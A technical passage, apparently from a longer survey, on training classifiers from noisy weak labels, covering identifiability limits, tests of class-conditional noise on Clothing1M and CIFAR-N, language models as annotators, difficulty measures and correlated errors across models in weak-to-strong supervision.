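| Truly safe | 400 | 800 |
| Harmful, but weak label "safe" | 200 | 0 |
| Safe, but weak label "harmful" | 0 | 200 |
| Total with weak label "harmful" | 600 | 600 |
| Best answer for the whole group | harmful | safe |

The student gets 600 labels of each kind in both worlds, and ten million more weak labels would still split evenly. Whichever label the student picks for the group, it misclassifies two thirds of the group in one world and one third in the other. Statisticians call such a truth non-identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of this type cannot determine it. The supervisor in the example isn't especially bad. On sarcastic messages, it flips 25% of the labels in one class and none in the other.

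Anchor points such as open threats and greetings don't help when flip rates vary with the input, because the developer can't infer anything about the rates for sarcasm from the rates for open threats.

Im and Grigas prove that for every method there is a problem on which its expected excess error is at least ρ/16, however many weak labels it gets, where ρ is an upper limit on the sum of the two flip rates at any input. For training on uncorrected weak labels, their upper bound has an irreducible error of 3ρ, measured as misclassification rate. They conclude that ignoring the noise is optimal, but this holds only up to a constant factor of 48. With ρ = 0.1, the bounds put the worst-case irreducible error between 0.6 and 30 percentage points. Because ρ depends on the worst input, a supervisor that does badly on 1% of inputs has the same ρ as one that does equally badly on all of them. Signal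 strength is more informative because it depends on how many inputs are affected.

Class-level noise has a milder version of the problem. If 84% of the weak labels in one group are "harmful", the group may be entirely harmful with 16% of its labels flipped, or 84% harmful with no errors. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) proves that even class-level flip rates are non-identifiable without some structural assumption. Assuming that anchor points exist is enough, because the same flip rates apply to every input.

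For input-dependent noise, the developer needs information about the ambiguous inputs themselves. It can come from several places:

- **Gold labels.** If a developer labels 25 sarcastic messages correctly and goes with the majority, the verdict is right about 96% of the time in either world. These labels have to come from the sarcastic messages.
- **Confidence scores.** In world A, every sarcastic message labeled "harmful" really is harmful, while in world B only two thirds are. A supervisor that reports how likely each of its labels is to be correct would therefore separate the worlds, provided that its confidence is accurate on exactly the inputs it finds difficult.
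- **Structure.** If both classes had to share a flip rate below one half at each input, an even split of weak labels would mean an even split of true ones, and both worlds would be ruled out.

Researchers have proposed several other structural assumptions. *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) lists limits on the flip rates and noise that depends on parts of an input, and itself relies on a causal model of how inputs and labels arise. *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise* (2024) splits each input into a component that determines the true label and one that is sensitive to noise. It proves that a causal version of the input's own transition matrix is identifiable if one can recover the noise-sensitive component. Each assumption rules out one of the two worlds, but one cannot confirm from weak labels alone that it ruled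 out the right one.

Learning from a deterministic weak model is harder still. If its mistakes were the truth, a perfect labeler would produce exactly the same labels, so the labels alone can't reveal which ones are wrong. The usual condition that the two flip rates add up to less than 1 excludes this case. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) states that this condition requires the weak label to be informative at each input, not just to agree with the truth on average. The accuracy that a developer measures on a random gold sample is such an average.

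### Why rare inputs are the hardest to correct

Loss correction can fail on rare inputs even when it uses the exact local flip rates, because Liu's bound for it relies on many similar items. Liu treats these items as repeats of one input and assumes the network learns whatever label mixture the correction produces.

Take an input that appears three times, where both classes have a flip rate of 30%:

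| Correct weak labels | Probability | Weight on the true class, uncorrected | Weight on the true class, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 34% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 44% | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 1 of 3 | 19% | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 0 of 3 | 3% | 0 | 0 |

Correction moves the student further toward the majority label. This helps when the majority is right and hurts when it is wrong, except in the last row, where the student can't do any worse. The majority is wrong 19% of the time here, but less than 2% of the time when an input appears 25 times. Liu also proves a lower limit on the chance of harm, and this limit is substantial for inputs that appear only a few times. An input that appears once gets no benefit, because its corrected label is the same as its weak label.

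Label smoothing, which moves a little of each label's weight to the other classes, does better than loss correction when the majority is wrong and worse when it is right. Liu therefore considers it safer for rare inputs. Peer loss, which subtracts the loss on a randomly mismatched input and label and needs no matrix, behaves much like loss correction. It pushes the student toward confident answers, which tend to be right for common inputs but are often wrong for rare ones.

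Memorizing wrong labels on a common input does more damage overall because the input appears more often in use, but those errors are also the easiest to fix. Liu worries more about rare inputs, which may have higher flip rates and may come from groups underrepresented in the data.

Learning from a weak model's labels probably works less well than this analysis suggests. In Liu's analysis, a learner can recover the correct label for common inputs because the errors are independent, so among 25 labels the correct ones outnumber the few bad ones. A weak model that misreads one sarcastic threat will probably misread 25 similar ones in the same way, so those 25 labels give the learner little more information than one.

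Liu also finds a gap in the proof behind backward correction. The proof averages over the possible weak labels while holding the model's prediction fixed, which makes the errors cancel. But the predictions of a network that has memorized its training labels depend on those labels, so the errors may not cancel even if the noise matrix is correct.

### What the theorems leave to measurement

These results depend most on ε, the share of inputs whose most probable weak label is wrong. Zhu and colleagues estimated ε for the noisiest CIFAR-N labels by training one linear classifier on the true labels and another on the human labels, then comparing their predictions. Although 40% of the human labels are wrong, they estimated that ε is at most 4%. Most annotator errors were therefore scattered enough that the correct label remained the most common one among similar images.

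A weak model could be anywhere between this case and the opposite extreme, where a student can tell every input apart and ε is the weak model's error rate. For a two-class supervisor with 84% accuracy, ignoring the noise then guarantees only that the student's error is at most 16%, no better than the supervisor's, and no method can guarantee less than 8%. Burns and colleagues found that strong students regularly beat their supervisors anyway. The guarantee assumes a student that can reproduce the supervisor's mistakes and trains until it does, and a real student may do neither. How much of the supervisor's error pattern it picks up depends on the particular model and training run.

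The right remedy depends on the size and pattern of the errors. If ε is small, a developer can train on the weak labels as they are. If the errors are large but random within each class, a class-level noise matrix will correct for them. If they are concentrated in certain kinds of input, the developer needs gold labels for those inputs. The two-world example shows that weak labels alone cannot, in general, distinguish these cases, and the CIFAR-N estimate required a classifier trained on true labels.

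## Statistical tests of the class-level assumption on real labels

If the class-level assumption holds, the weak labels for items of one true class should have the same frequencies in every group of inputs, however one forms the groups. A statistical test takes this as its null hypothesis, P(ỹ | y, x) = P(ỹ | y), and computes a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce differences between groups at least as large as those in the data. A very small p-value is evidence against the hypothesis.

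The test can be simple when gold labels are available. In the earlier example of 2,000 items, suppose the developer has gold labels for 100 items of class 1, of which 80 are easy and 20 are hard. At the supervisor's flip rates of 5% and 60%, about 4 easy items and 12 hard ones have wrong labels. If the two groups had the same flip rate, a difference this large would occur less than once in a million samples. But the developer has to know which items are hard. If the developer split the same 100 items by a feature unrelated to difficulty, the assumption would seem to hold.

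### Predictable errors in web labels

Training a network avoids the need to choose groups. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, show that the class-level assumption limits how well any network can predict weak labels that it has not seen. Even one that knew every true class could do no better than to give each class its most frequent weak label. The error rate on held-out weak labels therefore has a floor:

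floor = 1 − Σᵢ (share of class i) × (largest entry in row i of T)

For the message-screening matrix, with equal numbers of harmful and safe messages, the floor is 1 − (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 20%. If a network trained on some of the weak labels predicts the others with an error well below 20%, the supervisor's mistakes must depend on some feature of the messages. The measured error can also fall below the floor by chance, but the probability that it falls ε or more below is at most exp(−2mε²), where *m* is the number of held-out labels. The developer needs gold labels only to estimate the matrix and the class shares.

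Chen and colleagues applied the test to the photographs of Clothing1M, which fall into 14 classes. They trained an image network on 500,000 randomly chosen photographs, and it predicted the web labels of the rest with an error of 16.05%. The floor under class-level noise, calculated from the dataset's curated labels, was 38.17%. If the noise were class-level, a gap of 22 percentage points would have a probability below 10⁻²¹²⁵⁰. This probability treats the floor as exact, but the floor is itself an estimate. Sampling error in thousands of curated labels could not account for 22 points, so the conclusion would be in doubt only if the curated photographs differed systematically from the others.

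The size of the gap is more informative than the p-value. By the same estimates, at most 62% of the web labels are correct, yet the network matched 84% of them. It therefore predicted the website's wrong label for at least 22% of the photographs, which is more than half of all the wrong labels. This puts ε, the share of inputs whose most probable weak label is wrong, at 22% or more, compared with at most 4% for the noisiest CIFAR-N labels, which have a similar error rate. Two datasets with nearly the same error rate can therefore differ at least fivefold in how many errors a flexible student would learn.

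With two classes, the test can detect input dependence only if the most probable weak label is wrong for some items, so it misses milder kinds. In the example of 2,000 items, the floor is 16%. The best network predicts the wrong label for hard items and reaches an error of 12%, so about 940 held-out labels are enough to bring the bound below 5%. If the flip rate were 40% on hard items instead of 60%, and still 5% on easy ones, the floor and the best network's error would both be 12%, and the test would not reject the assumption however many labels it used.

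### Crowdworkers and synthetic labels with the same matrix

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, collected the CIFAR-N labels by paying workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to relabel the training images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Three workers labeled each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, and one worker labeled each CIFAR-100 image. About 18% of the individual CIFAR-10 labels were wrong. Taking a majority vote for each image lowered the error rate to 9%. The noisiest set, which uses a wrong label for every image that received at least one, has an error rate of 40%. On CIFAR-100, 40% of the labels were wrong.

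Since all the images already had trusted labels, Wei and colleagues could look directly at how the workers' errors varied within a class:

1. They trained a network on the trusted labels and used its internal representations to sort the images of each class into five clusters of similar images.
2. In each cluster, they counted how often the workers chose each label.
3. They drew synthetic labels from a class-level matrix with the same average rates as the workers and counted those too.
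4. They measured the distance between the human and the synthetic frequencies in each cluster. As a baseline, they measured how far the synthetic frequencies moved when the clustering changed slightly.

If the workers' errors depended only on class, the two kinds of distance should be similar. The human labels were much further away, with p-values of 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶ on CIFAR-10 and 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ on CIFAR-100. These values are probably too small, because Wei and colleagues repeated the measurement ten times on the same images and labels, so the repeats are not independent. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures. When the CIFAR-10 classes were tested separately, every class except automobiles had a p-value below 0.05.

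On CIFAR-100, the test found evidence of input-dependent noise in only about 50 of the 100 classes. Wei and colleagues concluded that the noise in the other classes may depend on class alone. The test may instead have had too little data to detect input dependence there, since each class has only 500 images, or about 100 per cluster.

Some of the input dependence comes from the gold labels. When a photograph shows a man holding a flatfish, the gold label is "flatfish", but many workers chose "man". The test counts their answers as errors on a particular kind of image, although both labels are right. Much of the remaining pattern follows the class. Workers mostly confused each class with a few similar ones, and in the noisiest set they labeled 28% of trucks as automobiles.

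### A small p-value and the size of the loss

A p-value depends on sample size as well as on the size of the departure from the class-level assumption. With 500,000 held-out labels, a gap of one percentage point on Clothing1M would have given a p-value below 10⁻⁴³.

Wei and colleagues came closer to measuring how much input-dependent errors reduce accuracy by training the same network on human labels and on synthetic labels with the same noise transition matrix. With ordinary training on the noisiest CIFAR-10 labels, accuracy was 77.7% for human labels and 86.7% for synthetic ones. On CIFAR-100, the difference was only 1.2 percentage points, although the test had rejected the class-level assumption there too.

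Even these differences don't show how much a class-level correction loses. On the noisiest human labels, forward correction with an estimated matrix gained 2.1 points over ordinary training. On the matching synthetic labels, which satisfy its assumption by construction, it gained 0.2. The gain on human labels is not much larger than the variation between training runs, so it is weak evidence that the correction works better there. But it does show that a test's rejection of the class-level assumption is not enough for a developer to conclude that the correction will be useless.

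### A similarly named test with a different null hypothesis

*Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (Poyiadzi, Twomey and Yang, 2021) and *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Noise Using Local Maximum Likelihood* (Yang, Poyiadzi and colleagues, 2024) also test for class-conditional noise, but as the alternative to a null hypothesis of uniform noise, in which both classes have the same flip rate. Rejecting the null means that the two rates differ, but does not show whether they vary with the input.

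The tests need no gold labels, but an expert has to supply inputs that are equally likely to belong to either class. Both papers call these anchor points, but they differ from the anchor points described earlier, so "balanced points" is a clearer name. If μ and ν are the flip rates of the two classes, the noisy probability at a balanced point is (1 − μ + ν) / 2, which equals one half only when the rates are equal. The test fits a model to the noisy labels and checks whether its prediction at the balanced points is further from one half than sampling error would explain.

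The 2021 test fits a logistic regression with a straight dividing line between the classes. Yang and colleagues replaced this with a regression that fits each neighborhood of the data separately. They compared the two tests on artificial data with four clusters arranged so that no straight line separates the classes. When the arrangement was asymmetric, the older test gave false alarms on clean labels more often as the sample grew, while the new one did not.

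Yang and colleagues' real-world case is a two-floor house where seven receivers record the signal strength of wearable devices. A technician carried two wearables through every room in less than half an hour and logged each location in an app, producing about 1,200 readings, each labeled with a floor. They expected no label noise. As balanced points, they used up to eight readings from the stairs. The p-values fell below the cut-off as the number of balanced points grew when the training data included the stair readings, assigned to one of the floors, but stayed above it when the stairs were left out of training.

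They attribute the rejection to the arbitrary assignment of the stairs to a floor. This problem affects one group of inputs, but the test could detect it only as a difference between classes. The test can also miss input-dependent errors entirely. If both classes have the same flip rate at a balanced point, the noisy probability there is one half whatever the rate is, so a supervisor that fails far more often on hard items than on easy ones could pass.

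### Language models as annotators

None of these labels came from a model, and a weak model's errors may have a different structure. Three workers often disagree about the same image, which is why a majority vote halved the error rate on CIFAR-10. A deterministic model gives the same answer every time, so voting can't correct its errors. A developer can still run the test of Chen and colleagues on a model's labels by training a student on some of them and measuring how well it predicts the rest. Studies of language models as annotators offer less direct evidence, because the social scientists who use the models to label texts mainly want to know how the errors affect later statistics.

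In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared language models' answers on MMLU-Pro, a test of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. Pairs of models that each scored above 60% disagreed on 16% to 38% of the questions, so models with similar scores make different mistakes. Their mistakes are still related, since two models that each got 70% right and erred independently would disagree on at least 42% of the questions. The lower observed rates suggest that many of the same questions are hard for all of the models.

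Yang and Wang then simulated the effect of such errors on a study of a new antibiotic. Each of 10,000 patient records either mentions a side effect or does not, and the true effect of the drug on this outcome, as a logistic regression coefficient, is 1.0. Three imaginary annotators label the records:

| Errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of all labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
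| Misses 25% of side effects among treated patients, 1% among the others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of side effects among treated patients, 30% among the others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator gives the estimate closest to the truth. A class-level matrix would barely improve the second annotator's estimate. About 50% of treated patients and 30% of the others have the side effect, a difference of 20 percentage points, but this annotator's labels give rates of 37.5% and 30%. The annotator misses 16% of side effects overall, so the correction divides both rates by 0.84, which raises the difference from 7.5 points to about 9.

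A formula in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) shows that the errors can bias a comparison between groups even if they average zero. If a model scores one of two equally large groups too high by δ/2 and the other too low by δ/2, its average error is zero, but the estimated difference between the groups is off by δ. According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), errors related to the data's features can bias an estimate in any direction and even reverse its sign.

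Yang and Wang relabeled the texts of two published studies with eight language models, and the results changed substantially. In a trial of a reading program with 5,494 pupils, the effect was 0.44 with human graders' essay scores and between 0.19 and 0.35 with the models' scores. The other study tested whether Russian state television mentions Russian officials more often in good economic news than in bad. Crowdworkers' labels gave a difference of about 0.24 in favor of good news, but labels from two of the eight models gave a difference in the opposite direction.

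Yang and Wang did not measure how the errors in these two studies relate to other variables, but the reversed sign is evidence about what the errors depend on. Class-level noise multiplies the difference between two groups by 1 − μ − ν, which cannot reverse its sign as long as the flip rates μ and ν add up to less than 1. If the crowdworkers were right and the reversal wasn't a sampling accident, the two models' errors must have depended on something besides the true class, such as whether the news was good or bad. A class-level correction would make the estimate worse, because dividing by 1 − μ − ν enlarges the difference without changing its sign.

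Papers on annotation use "systematic" in different senses. In *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), systematic errors include consistent misclassification of certain topics, as they do here. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, call an error systematic if it comes from ambiguity in the task, and random if it comes from the particular model or person. By their definition, a model that misses every sarcastic threat that people easily recognize would be making random errors. They estimate the two parts by comparing the model's error rate with that of human annotators. If people err on 10% of items and the model on 30%, their formula attributes 10 / (10 + 30), or a quarter, of the model's errors to the task, which is 7.5 percentage points. The result is the same whether the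 model and the people fail on the same items or on different ones, so this estimate doesn't test the class-level assumption.

### Several imperfect annotators instead of gold labels

Researchers usually correct biased estimates with a random sample of gold labels. *Large Language Models* (2024), an econometric framework for research with model-generated labels, recommends using such a sample to estimate the bias and remove it. This works whatever pattern the errors have, but it corrects a summary statistic and does not identify which labels are wrong.

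*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) uses three or more imperfect annotators instead. Three yes-or-no annotators can produce eight combinations of labels, and for texts of a given kind, the frequencies of these combinations give seven independent numbers. If the annotators err independently once the true label and the kind of text are fixed, these numbers depend on seven unknowns: the share of texts whose true label is yes and two error rates for each annotator. One can therefore solve for the error rates without gold labels, separately for each kind of text. The paper describes texts by measured features, such as embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's content), and applies the two-class inversion with error rates that depend on these features.

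A fourth annotator lets researchers check the independence assumption, because nine unknowns then have to account for 15 frequencies. Egami and Shin point out that passing this check does not prove independence. They suggest choosing models from different families and, where some gold labels exist, testing whether the annotators' errors are still correlated within each true class. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the assumption because language models share training data and alignment procedures and may therefore make the same mistakes. For example, three models that all miss sarcastic threats would agree with one another on every such message. Without the assumption, the data give only a range of possible answers, and even this requires outside information about the models' accuracy.

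Egami and Shin tested their method on 1,412 online complaints to Chinese officials that experts had labeled. They estimated how accusing a local official of wrongdoing relates to whether the complaint gets reported upward. The expert labels gave a coefficient of −1.04, while labels from single language models gave estimates from −1.87 to −0.39. Their method, which combines three models' labels, gave −0.84, and a correction based on 500 gold labels gave −1.28. Over 500 resamples of the data, their method's 95% confidence intervals contained the expert estimate 86% of the time, compared with 98% for the gold-label correction. In a simulation with independent annotator errors, coverage was 95%, so the lower coverage on the real complaints may come from mistakes that the three models shared.

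## Where weak models make their mistakes

Tests on real labels can show that errors depend on the input, but not which inputs are responsible. The usual guess is that weak models fail on hard inputs. Checking this requires a measure of difficulty, and the measures researchers use often give different results.

### Measures of difficulty

Some language tasks had no difficulty ratings, so Burns and colleagues derived them by training models of increasing size on gold labels and testing them on held-out items. An item's difficulty is the size of the smallest model that gets it right along with every larger model. If only the second smallest of four models fails on an item, the item's difficulty is the size of the third smallest, and the smallest model's success is treated as luck.

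Item response theory, a method from educational testing, puts items on a continuous scale. It gives each model an ability θ and each item a difficulty *b*, and assumes that

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it, and a model whose ability is two units higher has an 88% chance. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used this method to estimate item difficulty in 25 benchmarks. For ordinary questions, they ran 12 language models with 1.7 to 397 billion parameters up to 32 times on each item. They prefer this method to an average failure rate because they think difficulty should also reflect how capable the failing models are. With this formula, however, both methods rank the items identically if every model attempts every item equally often, because an item's estimated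 difficulty then depends only on its total number of correct answers.

Some datasets come with human difficulty ratings. The chess website Lichess rates puzzles as if they were players, so a puzzle gains points when someone fails to solve it and loses points when someone succeeds. MATH, a collection of competition problems, has five difficulty levels assigned by people.

A weak model's confidence, the probability it gives to its own answer, is the easiest measure to obtain because every weak label comes with one. Burns and colleagues found that their weak models were typically well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the labels given with 80% confidence are right.

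### How far the measures agree

Burns and colleagues had GPT-4 judge which of two questions was easier, then turned its choices into difficulty ratings. These ratings, human ratings and weak-model confidence agreed fairly well on reasoning tasks such as MATH, but not on some language tasks. GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder, although the extra text may have made them easier for small models.

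*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) estimated the difficulty of 500 MATH problems from models' answers. The median estimate rose with the difficulty level assigned by humans, but estimates varied more at higher levels, and a few groups, such as the easiest geometry problems, did not follow this trend. Confidence also follows the human levels. When *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) raised the confidence threshold for keeping weak labels in the training set, the average level of the remaining questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66.

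People and models differ much more on exams. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave four exams to 21 language models, estimated each item's difficulty from the models' answers, and compared it with the difficulty that real test-takers had experienced:

| Exam | Rank correlation between model and human difficulty | Share of the hardest third for people that over 90% of models solved |
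|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 70% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 22% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 26% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 32% |

Few items were easy for people but hard for models. Among the third of items that people found easiest, no exam had more than 1.3% that most models got wrong. The correlations between human and model difficulty are low partly because the models did so well. At least 90% of the models solved each of 76% of the medical questions, and model results can't rank items by difficulty if nearly every model solves them. Difficulty rankings from a pool of weaker models might match those of people better.

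Li and colleagues also asked the models to rate how hard each item would be for students. The ratings barely predicted the models' own mistakes. Given an item that a model got wrong and one that it got right, the model had rated the first as harder only 56% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5 reached 67%. This is consistent with the good calibration that Burns and colleagues found, because Li and colleagues showed the models the correct answer and asked about students' difficulty, not the models' own chances. A developer looking for a supervisor's errors should therefore use the probability the supervisor assigns to its answer, not its rating of the question's difficulty.

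### Error rates from easy to hard

Error rates rise steeply from easy to hard questions. Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CritICL*, tested two sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open language models from 2024, on five sets of mathematics problems. These are the error rates when the prompt contained no worked examples:

| Problem set | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
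| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 17.6% | 11.5% |
| MATH | 57.9% | 36.8% |
| AMC 2023 (competition) | 85.2% | 79.5% |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition) | 90.4% | 85.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 91.3% | 87.2% |

The strongest current models do far better, but they are not weak supervisors. The larger model leads by 21 percentage points on MATH, which is in the middle of the difficulty range, and by 4 to 6 points on the other sets. Both models solve most of the easy problems and fail on most of the hard ones, so the smaller model's extra errors are mostly on problems of medium difficulty.

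These sets differ in topic and format as well as difficulty, so chess puzzles allow a cleaner comparison. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) pooled the results of several language models and found that each additional 200 points of Lichess rating multiplied the odds of solving a puzzle by 0.72 for puzzles of one or two moves and by 0.45 for puzzles of three to five moves. If models solved half of the puzzles of each length at one rating, they would solve about 27% of the short ones and 8% of the long ones rated 600 points higher.

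The paper computed the correlation between rating and solve rate over a handful of 200-point rating groups, and found −0.94 for short puzzles and −0.996 for long ones. Averaging within groups removes the differences between puzzles with the same rating, so these figures overstate how well a rating predicts failure on a single puzzle. Burns and colleagues warned that some puzzles that are easy for people can be hard for models, and vice versa.

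### Unusual inputs

An input can also cause errors because it is unlike most of the training data, which is different from being difficult. A competition problem in standard wording is hard but ordinary, while a child's correct answer full of spelling mistakes is easy for a teacher to grade but unlike most text a model has seen.

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of language models that grade short answers, found evidence that human disagreement is a poor guide to model errors. Models did not reliably do worse on the items where human graders disagreed most, and they did badly on some items that people graded consistently, particularly when grading meant working out the meaning of messy writing. The paper attributes many model failures to children's spelling and to the way models split words into fragments, whereas human disagreement often comes from vague grading rules. Larger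 models graded only slightly better. Confirming the role of spelling would require comparing usual and unusual answers to the same question.

The Estonian names missing from the lookup lists and the low-contrast dog photographs were also unusual inputs, and confidence may be least useful on inputs like these. Uzunoğlu and colleagues cite a 2021 finding that confidently wrong weak labels can completely derail a student when the data differ from what the supervisor was trained on.

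Atypicality has the advantage that a developer can estimate it without checking any answers, for example from the distance between an input and the training examples in the model's internal representations.

### Measuring whether two models make the same mistakes

Two accurate models agree on most answers because both are usually right, so raw agreement exaggerates how similar their mistakes are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA):

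CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the average probability, across questions, that the models choose the same option when each samples its answer from its own probabilities. Chance agreement is the agreement expected between two models with the same accuracies that answer correctly independently of each other and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options.

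Suppose two models each get 70% of four-option questions right. By chance, both are right on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of questions and choose the same wrong option on 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 3%, so chance agreement is 52%. If they actually agree on 76%, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than chance predicts.

Two models can have a positive CAPA only because the same items are hard for both, so a positive value doesn't prove that they share a particular flaw. For example, two supervisors like the one described earlier could each be wrong on 5% of the easy items and 60% of the hard ones, with errors that are independent within each group. They would agree on 82.8% of the items, compared with 73.1% by chance, which gives a CAPA of 0.36.

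Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 language models on two collections of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they don't think difficulty explains the trend. This result is also mild evidence against the idea that shared mistakes are concentrated on the hardest questions.

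They then tested whether similarity matters for weak-to-strong training. They paired four weak supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion and trained each of the 12 pairs on 15 language tasks. Before training, they measured CAPA between the supervisor and the student. The more similar the two were, the less the student improved, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this came from the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student. Controlling for that difference weakened the correlation to −0.35, which was still statistically significant. The 180 runs reuse the same tasks and models, so they provide less evidence than 180 independent runs would.

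Their explanation is that a dissimilar supervisor has knowledge the student lacks. On average, the students got 75.1% right before weak training and 82.5% after, while the supervisors got 79.2% right. When the supervisor got a test item right and the student got it wrong after training on gold labels, the weakly trained student was right 42% of the time. The student may have gotten some of those items right before training too.

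### Shared errors across many models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer on questions they both get wrong. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions on one public leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% if models chose among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, it was 60%, compared with 33%. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

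Models from the same developer or with the same base architecture agreed more. Accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for developer and architecture. The tests may explain part of this agreement, because question writers deliberately make some wrong options tempting. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as making the same mistake, and this should happen more often to accurate models.

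Models' errors are also correlated outside multiple-choice tests. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The correlation was 0.78 without the questions whose answers the models might have seen in training. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but takes it from other research. A surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, so a fair comparison would need people and models to forecast the same questions.

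Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label the mistakes that small and large models made on about 15,000 mathematics questions, grouped the labels into types, and ranked the types by frequency. The rankings for the smallest Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and the 72-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.79. Combining three small Qwen models raised it to 0.91, and the same procedure for the Llama family gave 0.88. Across families, the correlation fell to between 0.43 and 0.46. Since all the models answered questions from the same sources, the questions alone can't explain the similarity within a family. The labels are fairly reliable, since GPT-4o-mini agreed with human annotators almost as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

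The comparison covers types of mistakes, not individual questions, so two models could both make mostly algebra errors but on different problems. Still, it suggests that a student partly shares the weaknesses of a supervisor from its own model family.

### Scattered errors and consistent wrong answers

A high error rate on hard items doesn't by itself determine what a student would learn from the labels. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model that is wrong 90% of the time on a problem could give hundreds of different wrong numbers, and the right answer might still be its most common one, or it could give the same wrong number whenever it is wrong.

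Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated self-consistent errors from scattered ones on science and trivia questions. For each question a model got wrong, they sampled 15 more answers and called the error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning. Scattered errors were much rarer in larger Qwen and Llama models, while self-consistent ones were about as common or slightly more common. Self-consistent errors are also harder to detect with a common confidence check that measures how much repeated answers disagree. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the science questions, this check ranked a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one 88% of the time when the errors were scattered, but 46% of the time when they were self-consistent, which is worse than guessing.

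Their results also include some of the best evidence against shared clusters of errors. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 made a self-consistent error. This is compatible with the high agreement that Kim and colleagues found, because they counted only questions that both models got wrong, while the 9.6% is a share of all Qwen's consistent errors, including those on questions that Llama answered correctly. Two models may therefore fail on largely different questions and still favor the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong.

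In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) report findings that seem to conflict with the results on model size. They asked models each question at least 30 times and split the error into a consistent part and a random part. The random part's share of the error grew as models reasoned for longer. In larger models, this share shrank on easy questions and tended to grow on the hardest ones, though they describe the growth as noisy.

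Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, argue that the share of error counted as random is misleading. Whenever a model's most common answer is right, the formula counts all its error on that question as random. A model that gives the right answer eight times out of nine therefore scores 1, the maximum for randomness, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125. The score can rise simply because a model gets more questions right. They reanalyzed three families of open models on the hardest fifth of a general-knowledge test, using four other measures, such as how often two answers to the same question differ. On every measure, the largest model in each family was steadier than the smallest.

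The property they criticize is less of a problem for weak labels. If a model's most common answer is right, a majority vote over repeated answers removes its occasional errors. The remaining errors are those where the most common answer is wrong. Tan and colleagues' count of consistent errors comes closer to measuring these errors, because it starts from the model's top answer.

A weak model can get one question wrong consistently without making a systematic error across questions. For example, it may give the same wrong birth year for an obscure painter every time. A student can't tell from the question that the year is wrong, so it can inherit the error only by memorizing it. If a model misses every sarcastic threat, however, its student can learn that mistake as a rule.

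### What observation cannot settle

Difficulty measures based on model failures cannot show that failures concentrate on difficult items. Under the definition Burns and colleagues used, the model just below an item's difficulty always fails on it, so small models' errors must rise with measured difficulty even if the failures have nothing else in common.

A fairer test estimates difficulty from some models and predicts the errors of others. Sun and colleagues came closer to this by repeating their estimates with one model left out at a time, and found them stable. But item response theory gives each item a single difficulty, so it assumes that the same items are hard for all models. Human ratings avoid the circularity, but the exam results show that they can predict model errors poorly. Measures of atypicality that ignore the answers also avoid it, but they miss hard items that look ordinary.

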